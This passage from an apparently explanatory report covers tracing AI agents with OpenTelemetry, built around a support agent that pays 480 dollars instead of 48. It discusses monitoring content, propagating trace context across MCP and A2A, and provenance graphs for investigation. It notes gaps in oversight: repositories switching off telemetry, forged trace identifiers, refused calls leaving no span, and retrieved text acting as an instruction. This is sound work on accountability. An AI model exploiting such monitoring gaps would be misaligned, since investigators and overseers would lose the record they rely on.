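OpenTelemetry hasn't settled how to write the reference on the span; that part of the specification is still marked "TODO". The shop's engineers know what their own references mean, but an insurer would need the shop to explain them and provide access to the stored text. If the shop deletes that text after a month but keeps its spans for years, most of the references will point to text that no longer exists.

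Some products restrict access to recorded content without requiring customers to build their own store. Snowflake, a data storage company, offers a gateway, which is a server that connects a company's programs to their models and tools. According to Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, only people with an approved role can open the full prompts and responses that the gateway records.

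### The case for and against recording

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because of storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and users' data. Access is probably the shop's biggest problem. Its order database may have strict rules about who can look up a customer, but a trace of the lookup copies part of that database into a tracing tool that every engineer on call can open. The tracing tool often runs on another company's servers. Customers also volunteer private details, such as an illness that explains why they are returning a product. If an agent passes a password to a tool as an argument, the trace will contain the password.

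Vendors that want this data still urge caution. Sentry tells developers to review what data their agent handles before recording inputs and outputs in production. Braintrust, another maker of monitoring tools, gives a similar warning about the content settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Security teams have good reasons to record content anyway. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how the security team at Elastic, a search and monitoring company, tracks Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Both can run code and reach internal systems, so the team wants to know what an agent is doing and why, to detect attacks and respond to incidents. Names and times aren't enough for that, because a span for a shell command that ran for half a second could mean that the agent listed a folder or deleted one.

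How much the shop loses by not recording content depends on what other records exist. The payment company has its own record of the 480 dollars, so an investigator can probably recover the amount without the trace. Probably no one else has a record of what the model read. The order database shows the orders' current state, which may differ from what the lookup returned that day. So when an action leaves a record elsewhere, the results the agent received beforehand may be more valuable in a trace than the action's arguments.

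The shop could also leave out the conversation and record only the order numbers and amounts, as custom attributes on the lookup and payment spans. An investigator would then know what the shop paid and which orders the agent had to choose from, and the trace would contain very little personal data. She still wouldn't know whether the customer had mentioned 48 dollars, which matters a lot if the customer only wrote "please refund my order".

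### Filtering, truncation and redaction

An operator who records content can still remove parts of it. Filtering drops whole messages or kinds of content, truncation cuts text off at a maximum length, and redaction replaces sensitive parts with a placeholder.

Truncating recorded results can mislead an investigator about who is to blame. Suppose the shop's instrumentation cuts off every recorded lookup result after the first order. The trace then shows that the lookup returned order 5521, for 48 dollars, and that the model asked for approval of order 5530, which appears nowhere in its recorded input. An investigator would reasonably conclude that the model had made the order up. In fact, it picked the wrong one of two real orders, and the shop may share the blame if its lookup tool presents orders confusingly. OpenTelemetry suggests shortening individual texts so that the JSON around them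 stays valid, which keeps the record readable but doesn't solve this problem. Recording the original length would at least show the investigator that something is missing.

Filtering can be even harder to detect. If the shop drops every tool result, the recorded messages look the same as if the program had never passed the two orders to the model. According to its documentation, the open-source agent OpenClaw lets users choose which classes of content to record, and it limits the length of that content and redacts it. But when OpenClaw runs an outside agent such as Codex, the spans for that agent's tool calls contain no content, whatever classes the user chose.

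Redacting only the email address does little harm to the refund trace, whereas masking every number would make the two orders look identical. But if every address becomes `[EMAIL]`, nobody can tell whether the same customer appears in two traces. The shop can avoid this by replacing each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key, so that the same address always produces the same code. Proving later what a placeholder replaced requires cryptographic methods, which belong with the other protections against changes to a record.

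Redaction also has to cover every copy, including those outside the content attributes. Anthropic warns that Cowork's export includes users' email addresses, connected folder paths and error messages whatever the content setting, and that an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it. Anthropic suggests redacting these at the collector, which protects the stored record but happens after the data has left the agent.

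A provider can also remove content from records that already exist. Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies a feed of their activity on Claude. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic removed file names and document titles from this feed, including for past activity. The identifiers remain, and companies can look up the names using a key with a separate permission. This is good for privacy, but a company that saved the feed in August would have names that the feed no longer supplied in October.

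### Defaults in current products

Anthropic released OpenTelemetry tracing for the Claude Platform, its developer service, in public beta on 14 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), the traces record latency, token counts and identifiers for each agent turn, model call and tool use. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), an outside guide to Anthropic's setup pages, lists "Metadata only" as the default for traces from Anthropic's servers and "Full content" as the alternative.

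A customer can also collect spans from Anthropic's code library inside its own program. According to Digital Matters, the server's traces include tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search, but not tools that run in the customer's program. The library covers the customer's tools if the library's tool runner executes them, but it doesn't cover tools that Anthropic runs. The shop's payment tool runs in the shop's program, so with only the server's traces and the default setting, the shop would have neither a span for the payment nor its amount.

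Other products have different defaults. The table adds information from Anthropic's Cowork documentation, Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*, Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* and Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness*.

| Product | Content by default | What changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Platform, traces from the server | None | The "Full content" setting |
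| Claude Code | None; it redacts prompts and tool arguments | Separate settings for prompts, tool details and tool content |
| Claude Cowork | None | A content capture setting |
| Claude for Microsoft 365, with the customer's own collector | Prompts, tool inputs and outputs, document references | The customer chooses whether to set up the collector |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Prompts and responses | The customer chooses whether to set up the export |
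| Snowflake Cortex AI Gateway | None | A setting for payload capture |

Anthropic's products handle this content differently, and the difference seems to depend on their purpose. Content is optional in the Claude Platform traces, which the company presents mainly as a way to debug and improve agents. The Microsoft 365 export, which it describes as an audit trail, includes content by default.

Cloudflare's gateway exports prompts and completions as `gen_ai.prompt_json` and `gen_ai.completion_json`, so software that looks for OpenTelemetry's standard message attributes won't find them. Because the gateway handles requests to the model, its spans would contain the model's request for a 480-dollar payment but not the payment itself, which the shop's program makes.

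Defaults also change. Niemi reported in April 2026 that Cowork sent full details automatically, but according to Anthropic's later documentation, it sends only metadata by default. To work out why a Cowork record has no prompts, an investigator needs to know when the session took place and which settings applied. Anthropic also says that sessions started on the web or in the mobile app carry only metadata, even if the company using Cowork has switched content capture on.

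A code repository's settings files can't switch on telemetry or content capture in Claude Code, so a downloaded project can't use them to send a developer's prompts to a stranger. But Anthropic's documentation says a repository can still switch off a type of telemetry, unless a company's managed settings or certain other settings fix that choice. A company that wants to rely on these records should therefore fix the settings centrally.

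If the shop left content capture off on the day of the refund, it can't recover the missing messages from Anthropic's compliance feed. Help Net Security's *Security tools can now scan Claude Enterprise chats and uploads* (2026) reports that the feed contains prompts, responses and tool calls for customers of Claude Enterprise, the version for companies' own staff. Claude Platform customers, who build agents like the shop's, get only a list of activities.

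## Carrying one trace across agents, tools and organisations

Several programs may write the refund trace. Suppose the support agent runs on the shop's servers, the order lookup is a small MCP server on the same machine, a supplier runs the policy agent, and a payment company runs `issue_refund` on its own MCP server. Each program creates spans only for its own work. The spans form one trace only if every call carries two identifiers, one for the trace and one for the span that made the call. These identifiers and a few flags make up the trace context, and passing it along is called propagation.

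Google could build propagation into Dapper because it owned the libraries at both ends of every call. Separate companies need an agreed format. OpenTelemetry uses *Trace Context* (2019), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that defines HTTP headers for propagation and the format of their values.

### The traceparent value

The most important header is `traceparent`. When the support agent calls the policy agent, it might send this one:

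```
traceparent: 00-7c1e4b0a93d25f68b1047ae6c95d3f20-d4417be0936fa52c-01
```

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier | `7c1e4b0a93d25f68b1047ae6c95d3f20` | 32 hexadecimal digits (16 bytes), the same for the whole trace |
| Parent identifier | `d4417be0936fa52c` | 16 hexadecimal digits (8 bytes), the span that made the call |
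| Flags | `01` | Eight on-off settings, of which `01` means that the caller sampled the request |

W3C's *Trace Context Level 3*, a draft of a later edition, allows only lowercase hexadecimal digits in these headers and forbids version `ff`. Neither identifier may be all zeros, according to HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the documentation for a library that reads and writes the headers.

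A receiver can discard even a valid value. kalyanaj (2023), a member of the W3C group, explained to OpenTelemetry's developers that Level 2 of the standard adds another flag, `02`, for trace identifiers whose last seven bytes are random. A sender that sets both flags writes `03`. But one version of OpenTelemetry's Go code, a copy of which is on git.secluded.site, discards the trace context if the flags exceed `02`. A receiver with that code would normally start a new trace. Level 2 became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of draft, in April 2023, and W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) still lists it as work to be delivered.

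In the refund, each program does the following. The table shortens every identifier to its first four digits.

| Program | Receives | Creates | Passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support agent | Nothing | Trace `7c1e`, root span `5e0c`, and a span for each call it makes | Trace `7c1e`, with parent `6a2d` to the order lookup, `d441` to the policy agent and `82f6` to the payment server |
| Order lookup | Trace `7c1e`, parent `6a2d` | Span `e84b` under `6a2d` | Nothing, if it only reads a local file |
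| Policy agent | Trace `7c1e`, parent `d441` | Span `0b93` under `d441`, and span `c7a8` for its model call | Trace `7c1e`, parent `c7a8`, to the model provider |
| Payment server | Trace `7c1e`, parent `82f6` | Span `39de` under `82f6`, and span `f015` for its call to the bank | Trace `7c1e`, parent `f015`, to the bank |

The trace identifier stays constant while the parent identifier changes at each hop, according to http.dev, a reference site on HTTP. A receiver therefore gets very little information about the chain behind a call. The `82f6` that the payment server receives doesn't show that a customer asked for 48 dollars or that a second agent approved 480. Anyone with only the payment company's spans sees a payment whose parent span is missing.

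Two other values can be sent with `traceparent`. `tracestate` holds extra information for particular tracing products. `baggage`, which has its own W3C standard, carries named values, such as `tenant.id=tenant-123`, to later programs.

### Why MCP puts trace context in the message

HTTP headers can't carry trace context to every MCP server. A client usually starts a local server, such as the order lookup, as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has. These messages have no HTTP headers. The client may also send unrelated requests over the same channel, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids servers to treat one connection as one conversation, so each message has to carry its own trace context.

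Even over HTTP, trace headers can cause errors when connections are reused. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes this problem in ContextForge, IBM's gateway between agents and MCP servers. The MCP library that ContextForge uses fixes the headers when it opens a connection. If the gateway put `traceparent` there and then reused the connection, every later request would carry the first request's identifiers. One customer's payment would appear in another customer's trace, which is worse than a missing link because the trace would look normal. ContextForge therefore sends no trace context over reused connections. IBM says reuse makes calls 10 to 20 times faster, so operators have to choose between that speed and a joined trace.

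MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a simple format for requests and replies, and requests can carry additional information in a `_meta` field. In April 2025, *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025) proposed that MCP officially reserve `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in that field. The proposal, Specification Enhancement Proposal 414 (SEP-414), became part of the specification released on 28 July 2026.

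Several programs already used `_meta` in this way, but not all with the same names. The demonstration in a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2025) sent `traceId`, `spanId`, `traceFlags` and `isRemote`, while Sentry (2025) documented `sentry-trace` and `baggage`. A server that looks for `traceparent` finds no usable parent in either message. MCP also normally requires a prefix on names in `_meta`. The Model Context Protocol page on SEP-414 warns that a developer who followed this rule and wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break the trace, so the three names are an explicit exception.

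The support agent's request for the payment could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": 5530, "amount": 480 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e4b0a93d25f68b1047ae6c95d3f20-82f61d0c5ab7e394-01"
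    }
  }
}
```

The protocol version and client capabilities are required, but `traceparent` is optional. (The specification's example of trace context omits both required fields, so a strict server would reject a copy of it.) The `id` of 7 only matches the reply to the request, and the client can reuse it later. The model's identifier for the tool call, `call_C3`, is missing because the protocol has no dedicated field for it. So if the shop doesn't send `traceparent`, the payment company's record has no standard identifier that leads back to the model's request.

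### Client and server spans

OpenTelemetry added a convention for MCP in January 2026, still in Development status, with one span for each side of a call, according to a feature request on GitHub. The caller writes a CLIENT span and the receiver writes a SERVER span, the kind for handling a request from outside. Both take their name from the MCP method and its target:

```
invoke_agent support_agent              INTERNAL  5e0c  shop
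└─ tools/call issue_refund              CLIENT    82f6  shop
   └─ tools/call issue_refund           SERVER    39de  payment company
        mcp.method.name                 tools/call
        mcp.protocol.version            2026-07-28
        jsonrpc.request.id              7
        gen_ai.operation.name           execute_tool
        gen_ai.tool.name                issue_refund
```

The pair is more useful than either span alone. If the connection fails after the payment company has issued the refund, the shop's span ends in an error and the payment company's span ends normally. The agent will probably tell the customer that the refund failed, and only the payment company's span shows that it succeeded.

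The number of spans per call varies. If the agent's framework has already created an `execute_tool` span, the MCP library for C# adds its attributes to that span instead of creating another on the client side, according to GitHub's *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (2026). A proxy between the agent and the server adds spans. In an example from FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, the client's span contains the proxy's span, which contains the remote server's spans. Someone who counts spans named `tools/call issue_refund` could easily find three for a single refund.

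OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists the attribute `mcp.session.id` for the session a message belongs to, but the attribute has already lost much of its use because the July specification abolished sessions. A server that needs to keep information between calls now issues its own identifier, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. To group one customer's calls, an investigator has to look for that identifier in the tool arguments, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

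### What the MCP libraries do

Reserving three names doesn't make any program send them. Most developers use one of MCP's official libraries (SDKs), and these differ a great deal:

| SDK | Creates spans | Trace context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | Yes | Sends and reads it automatically |
| C# | Yes | Sends it in `_meta` |
| TypeScript | No | Leaves the three keys intact for the developer to use |
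| Ruby | No | Leaves the three keys intact for the developer to use |

*Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added spans and trace context propagation to the Python SDK in March 2026. The tracing works over HTTP and over standard input and output. Before that, frameworks needed their own workarounds. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, patches private parts of the 1.x SDK so that a server in the same process can join the client's trace. It drops the patches for 2.x, which handles trace context itself.

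GitHub's *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414* explains that the maintainers chose not to depend on OpenTelemetry for TypeScript and Ruby. In Ruby, the developer must therefore write code to take `traceparent` out of `_meta` and pass it to a tracing library, as Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* shows. Otherwise, the server receives the value but ignores it.

Even in Python, the server keeps no spans until the operator installs an exporter, the component that sends them to storage. The Python SDK's documentation presents this as an advantage, since unused tracing adds almost no overhead. But the payment company could truthfully claim that its server traces every message while keeping no traces. On the day of the July release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support was being rolled out across Claude products, but support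 for a version of MCP doesn't imply that anyone records the calls.

### Other agents and subprocesses

The shop might reach the policy agent, which isn't a tool, through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for delegating tasks between agents. A2A normally runs over HTTP, so `traceparent` can travel as an ordinary header, but the calling program has to add it and the receiving program has to read it.

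A trace doesn't carry across agents automatically. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at IBM that connected six agents through A2A and gave them tools through MCP. Five of the agents recorded their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each wrote to its own log, so an engineer following one request had to join the logs of every agent it reached. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context over A2A would let engineers follow a request directly. All of these agents belonged to one team, whose product was an observability tool, so separate companies are unlikely to do better without an explicit agreement.

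Coding agents often act by running commands. When an agent runs a test script, it sends no HTTP request or JSON message that could carry the trace context, but it can set environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. OpenTelemetry's specification for this case puts the trace context in `TRACEPARENT`, `TRACESTATE` and `BAGGAGE`. The agent should set them only for the new program, so that two commands running at the same time can have different parent spans.

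Inheritance has an advantage over headers. If the agent starts a shell script that doesn't support tracing, and the script starts a test program that does, the test program still receives `TRACEPARENT`. But a long-running program keeps the value it started with. If the agent launches a web server in the background, the server may attribute its later work to a command that finished hours earlier.

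The trace can also include the editor in which a developer uses the agent. Many editors talk to coding agents through the Agent Client Protocol, which also sends JSON-RPC over standard input and output. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* proposed using `_meta` in the same way there. One trace could then pass from editor to agent in a message, from agent to test script in an environment variable, and from test script to web service in a header. Each change of carrier needs code to copy the identifiers, and the trace breaks wherever that code is missing.

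### When a link works better than a parent

A span can have only one parent. That suits a tool call for which the agent waits, but not every task has this shape.

If the shop queues its refunds for a nightly payment run, each message in the queue can carry the `traceparent` of the request that created it. A worker that pays refunds one by one can use that value to set the parent of each payment span. But a span can have only one parent, so if the worker pays 300 refunds in one batch, the payment span needs 300 links instead. Each link is stored on the payment span and points back to a request. An investigator can easily follow the links from the payment to the requests, but one who starts from a customer's complaint can trace the refund only as far as the queue, unless the tracing tool can search for links that point to the request's span.

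Long tasks cause similar difficulties. Under an MCP extension called Tasks (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can answer a tool call with a handle, a reference to work that continues in the background. The client then checks progress with `tasks/get`. The span for the original call ends when the server returns the handle, perhaps within a second, even if the work takes three days. Each check is a new request with its own parent identifier. The server could hold one span open for all three days, but OpenTelemetry's libraries normally export a span only when it ends, so a crash on the second day would erase it. It is safer to give each stretch of work its own trace, link it to the original call, and record the handle on every span.

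A tool may also have to wait for a person. If the payment server needs confirmation of the 480 dollars, it returns a request for input and finishes. The client asks someone at the shop and repeats the whole call with the answer attached. The trace now contains two server spans named `tools/call issue_refund`, but only the later one moved money. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), to connect them the server has to put its own identifier in `requestState`, which the client sends back with the repeated call.

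A broken connection can leave almost the same trace. Since July, a client that loses its connection during a call has to send the request again under a new number. If the payment company had already paid and doesn't check for duplicates, it pays twice. Two server spans can therefore mean one confirmed payment or two payments, and the surest way to tell is to check the payment company's accounts. Retries can also carry old identifiers by accident. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the documentation of a Go package for tracing MCP, describes a function that copies the metadata before each attempt so that a retry doesn't inherit the previous attempt's `traceparent`.

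Links also help when agents work in parallel. Suppose the support agent consults the policy agent and a fraud agent at the same time, then uses both replies in its next model call. The spans for the two consultations and the model call all have the support agent as their parent, and nothing in the tree shows that the replies fed into the model call. Two links from the model call would show this. These links are most useful when a reply is missing. If the fraud agent answered too late and the program went ahead without it, the start and end times might not reveal that, but the model call would have one link instead of two. The instrumentation has to add these links itself, since `traceparent` can name only one span.

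### What fails between organisations

The simplest failure is a server that ignores `traceparent`. The shop's trace then ends at its own client span.

Partial support is also common enough to matter. Google Cloud's MCP servers for products such as BigQuery, its data warehouse, can add one span to a customer's trace for each tool call, but none for the steps inside the call. They write the span only if the caller's sampled flag is on and the request passes authentication, authorisation and other internal checks. A call that Google refuses therefore leaves no server span, although someone investigating an agent that tried to exceed its permissions would want that record.

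When the propagation code fails, Strands Agents logs the error and lets the tool call continue, on the principle that telemetry must never stop the tool, so the customer still gets the refund but the trace has a gap. Receivers respond to the missing context differently, depending on their software. The Python SDK places the server span under whatever span is active on the server, and starts a new trace only if no span is active.

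A receiver can also start a new trace on purpose. *MCP Tracing*, a guide from the monitoring-tool maker Langfuse, describes separate client and server traces as the default, and as useful when different teams manage the two sides.

A payment company has good reason not to adopt every trace identifier it receives, because the sender can make one up. `traceparent` has no signature, and anyone who has seen a trace identifier can attach it to another call. A faulty client could give unrelated payments the same identifier, and a dishonest one could place its payment in somebody else's trace. MCP doesn't verify the client's name and version in `_meta` either, and its guidance to developers is not to rely on them for security. The company therefore needs authentication to prove who sent a call.

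Tracing libraries can forward baggage automatically, which creates a risk for the sender. If the shop's website puts a customer's email address in baggage to make traces easier to search, the address may reach the policy agent's supplier, the payment company and their suppliers. The Go package on pkg.go.dev uses baggage to carry the conversation identifier across MCP servers, so the payment company can see which payments came from the same conversation.

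IBM's gateway has baggage off by default. When an operator switches it on, the gateway accepts only names on a list and limits each request to 32 items and 8,192 bytes. Forwarding baggage to outside servers requires a separate setting. The gateway sends `traceparent` even when it doesn't forward baggage, so an organisation can keep the trace connected without sending customer details.

Random identifiers can reveal information too. A draft from the IETF (2024), the body that develops internet standards, warns that unauthorised parties could use trace headers to infer a network's structure. In a privacy review for W3C, Doty observed that the standard acknowledged the risks of tracking and disclosure but in some cases left the countermeasures unspecified or even discouraged them. W3C's 2025 charter requires the next edition to reduce these risks.

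Even if all of this works, propagation shares only identifiers, and the spans themselves stay where their owners put them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol describe a trace that follows a tool call through the client, the server and whatever the server calls, and appears as a single tree. The full tree appears only if everyone sends their spans to the same place, or to places that one person can search. A payment company has little reason to send its internal spans to a shop's monitoring tool. The shop will have span `82f6`, the payment company will have span `39de` with `82f6` as its parent, and an insurer will have to obtain both before either company deletes its record.

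Separate storage also helps accountability, because the shop can't edit the payment company's spans. If the two records agree on the time and the tool, and on the amount if both recorded it, the insurer has better evidence than it would get from one complete tree in the shop's own account.

### One joined trace or several linked ones

The payment company can use the shop's `traceparent` either to continue the shop's trace or to start its own trace with a link to the shop's span.

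| | One joined trace | Separate linked traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace identifier | Everyone uses the shop's | Each organisation creates its own |
| Where the connection is recorded | In the parent identifier of the payment company's span | In a link on the payment company's span |
| Finding all the spans | One search, if a single tool can reach them | One search per organisation, following the links |
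| Effect of a false identifier | The payment company's spans end up in the wrong trace | The payment company's trace stays intact but has a false link |
| Long or queued work | Can keep one trace going for days | Each stretch of work has its own trace |

A joined trace is the better choice within one company. An engineer investigating slow refunds can see every step on one timeline and has little reason to suspect that her colleagues forged an identifier.

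Between companies, separate traces with links are probably better. The payment company keeps control of its own identifiers and can decide how long to keep its traces, while the link still leads back to the shop's call. The drawback is that the shop doesn't know the identifier of the payment company's trace, so it can't use it to request that trace. W3C's charter mentions future work on carrying trace context in responses, which would solve this. In the meantime, the payment company could return its trace identifier in the `_meta` field of the reply, under a name the two companies agree on.

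Both companies could also record an ordinary refund number. It wouldn't show the order of calls or which agent made them, but it will probably stay in the payment company's accounts for years after both companies have deleted their traces.

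## What a trace shows of an agent's decisions

The refund went wrong in the support agent's second model call, when the model picked the wrong order, the 480-dollar one. The call ended without an error, and its span records `tool_calls` as the reason for stopping, as it would have if the model had picked the right order. With content capture on, a reader can see which order the model chose, but the reason for that choice is much harder to see.

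Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes an agent's reasoning as a black box in ordinary traces and claims that OpenTelemetry's agent spans "crack that open". In its example, a note beside a `chat` span reads "Model decides to search", but Greptime added that note for its readers. Without it, a reader would have to infer the decision from the search that follows.

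### Who or what made the choice

A decision point is a step at which the agent, a rule or a person settled what would happen next. Suppose the shop's program also has a guardrail that blocks refunds above 500 dollars. The refund then has these decision points:

| Who or what decides | Example | Standard span type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | It picks order 5530, asks for approval and asks for the payment | None of its own; the choice is inside a `chat` span |
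| A rule in the program | The guardrail lets 480 dollars through | None |
| A person | A manager confirms or refuses a payment (nobody did here) | None |

As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's list of operations did not include guardrails, handoffs or human approval. Unless developers record these steps under custom names, the trace does not show that a guardrail ran and allowed the payment, and a manager's approval may appear only as an unexplained pause between two spans.

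Responsibility depends partly on whether the model or the shop's code decided to consult the policy agent. If the model decided, it could have skipped the check, and the shop was relying on luck. If the code sends every refund to the policy agent, the shop had a real control, although it failed. When content capture is on, a reader can tell which happened by checking whether the model's output contains the request for approval. Otherwise, the main clue is the recorded reason the model stopped.

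A handoff can involve both the model and the program. In Sentry's example, the model calls a tool named `transfer_to_writer` and the program carries out the transfer. The developer also affects the handoff by choosing which transfer tools the model can call.

For a guardrail, an investigator would want to know which rule ran, what it checked, the result and what the program did next. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event could hold the result. Greptime's example is a relevance check that returns a score of 0.85 and the label "relevant", and Wang adds that the event can include an explanation. None of these fields records whether the program then stopped or continued, so a guardrail that only writes warnings could produce the same event as one that blocks payments.

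A program's choice among a model's answers is easy to miss. A program can request several candidate answers at once, and OpenTelemetry has an attribute for how many it requested, `gen_ai.request.choice.count`, but none for which one it used. If the shop requested three candidates and two of them named the 48-dollar order, the shop's selection rule caused the overpayment, and an investigator who looked only at the model would wrongly blame it.

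### The plan operation and other proposals

According to OpenTelemetry's introduction to its agent spans, an agent must be able to plan and carry out tasks by itself, but the April list of operations had none for planning. The new repository has since added one, `plan`, which was still in Development and unreleased in August. Wang warns that agent spans appear only if the framework or instrumentation emits them, and that they don't expose a model's private reasoning.

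A `plan` span suits an agent that writes a list of steps before it starts work. The support agent has no separate planning stage because it chooses each step in the model call just before it. Steinder and Franke describe planning as an ability that emerges from the language model, so many agents have no separate planning operation for instrumentation to time.

If the support agent had written a plan, it would probably have been a good one: find the order, check the policy, pay the refund and tell the customer. The agent followed all four steps but paid ten times too much because it made a mistake when finding the order. A recorded plan would be more useful if it had included a step to confirm the order with the customer and the agent had skipped it. An investigator could then see the omission by comparing the plan with the later spans, but would still have to check whether the agent had a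 good reason, since agents often revise their plans when they learn something new.

Developers have asked for broader conventions since at least October 2024, when gyliu513 (2024) asked OpenTelemetry, in *AI Agent framework Semantic Convetion*, to cover agent framework components such as agents, tools and tasks. Agents and tools now have operations, but the April list had none for tasks. The root span covers the same period as the task, but it has no standard attribute for the agent's goal.

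Anyone who compared the payment with a task record that read "refund 48 dollars" would see the overpayment. But someone would have to write that record, and if the model wrote it after reading the orders, it might well write "refund order 5530", which would match the mistake.

The conventions also define no unit between a task and a tool call. The customer sees the refund as a single action, but it appears in the trace as a lookup, an approval and a payment, and no standard attribute marks these as parts of the same action.

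### Why a parent is not a cause

Seven spans in the refund trace have the support agent's span as their parent. The parent identifier shows which operation started each span, but it is the same for all seven, so it can't show why one model call picked the wrong order.

The model's choice depended on its context, which is all the text it received in that call. Model call 2 had 701 input tokens, and 612 of them had already been in the input of model call 1, before the lookup. Some providers cache repeated text and report how much of it they reused. In Greptime's example, the second model call has 2,841 input tokens, including 1,523 from the cache. A reader can sometimes use these counts to see that a call depended heavily on earlier text, even when the trace doesn't contain that text.

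Suppose the customer had asked about a late parcel the day before, in the same conversation. To answer, the agent retrieved a help article that included advice to deal with the most recent order when a customer has several. The article stayed in the conversation history. When the customer asked for the refund, the model followed this advice and picked order 5530, the newer of the two.

The cause is now in another trace, under another root span. The conversation identifier may connect the two traces, but nothing connects the retrieval of the article to model call 2. The order of events is also misleading, because the lookup worked correctly but looks like the cause, having come immediately before the wrong choice. Whoever wrote the article probably had parcels in mind and never expected an agent to apply the advice to refunds.

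Ordinary software treats a help article as data to display, but an agent may treat it as an instruction. Steinder and Franke make a similar point about messages between agents, where a sentence in ordinary language can change how the receiving agent behaves. Any text in the context is therefore a possible cause of an agent's decision, including text that no one meant as a command.

In long tasks, even the full content of a model call may not be enough to trace advice to its source. Many agents shorten their history by replacing old messages with a summary, which could keep the article's advice in one line but omit its source and identifier. An investigator would need to find the model call that produced the summary and examine that call's input.

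### Provenance graphs

Provenance is the history of a piece of data, including where it came from and which processes and people contributed to it. W3C's PROV standard represents this history as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is whoever is responsible. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

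Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended the standard to AI agents. Their version has specific nodes for prompts, model calls, responses and tool executions. These are its main relations, applied to the refund:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `used` | An activity took in some data | Model call 2 used the two orders |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced some data | Model call 3 generated the request to pay |
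| `wasInformedBy` | An activity depended on another activity | The payment depended on model call 3 |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent was responsible for an activity | The support agent was responsible for the payment |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An agent was responsible for some data | The policy agent was responsible for the approval |

The graph below shows the refund with the help article included. Round brackets mark data and square brackets mark activities. The arrows run forward in time, as in Souza and colleagues' diagram, although PROV's relations point from a result back to its source.

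```
(customer's message)     (two orders)     (help article)
          │                    │                 │
          └────────────────────┼─────────────────┘
                               ▼
                        [model call 2]
                               ▼
                    (choice of order 5530)
                       │               │
                       ▼               │
              [policy model call]      │
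                       ▼               │
                  (approval)           │
                       │               │
                       └───────┬───────┘
                               ▼
                        [model call 3]
                               ▼
                 (request to pay 480 dollars)
                               ▼
                        [issue_refund]
                               ▼
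                      (480 dollars paid)
```

Model call 3 also read the three items at the top, but the drawing omits those arrows to keep it readable.

An investigator can start at the payment and follow the arrows back to the help article, which the span tree doesn't allow. She can also see that no arrow leads from the customer's message to the policy agent's model call. If the record is complete, the policy agent approved the refund without learning that the customer had asked for 48 dollars. Its supplier could then fairly argue that the shop had withheld the one fact that mattered.

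The shop can also follow the graph forward. Once it knows that the article is at fault, it can look for every other model call that read the article and check the refunds that followed. Souza and colleagues say their model should help users find both where wrong data originated and which later results a particular agent interaction affected.

The system still relies on instrumentation. A developer adds a line of code to each tool so that the system records its inputs and outputs, and wraps the model to record prompts and responses. The system misses any model call that doesn't go through the wrapper. About the agent itself, the first version records only a name and identifier, although the design has room for model and tool versions.

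Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of different settings, and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses which settings to use. Each choice informs the next, so a mistake in one layer can spread through a print with thousands of layers. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The evaluation shows that such a graph can be built and searched, but it doesn't measure how often someone using the graph would find the true source of an error.

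The printing agent is also an easier case than the shop's support agent. Its tool builds each prompt from named inputs, such as the layer and the scores, so the system can identify which data went in. The support agent's program sends one long history containing text from many sources. The program has to record where each piece of the history came from to draw the arrow from the help article. If the shop records full content, software could use the tool call identifiers to draw some arrows automatically, such as the one from the two orders.

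Even a perfect graph doesn't show which data the model relied on. The relation `used` means that the model received the data, and it applies equally to the help article, the two orders and a polite greeting. After a hundred steps, a model call may have hundreds of these arrows leading into it, most of them irrelevant to the choice. The graph narrows the search to data the model could have relied on. To find out whether the model relied on the help article, an investigator could repeat the call many times without the article, or look at the reasons the model gave.

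### Is the recorded reasoning the real reason?

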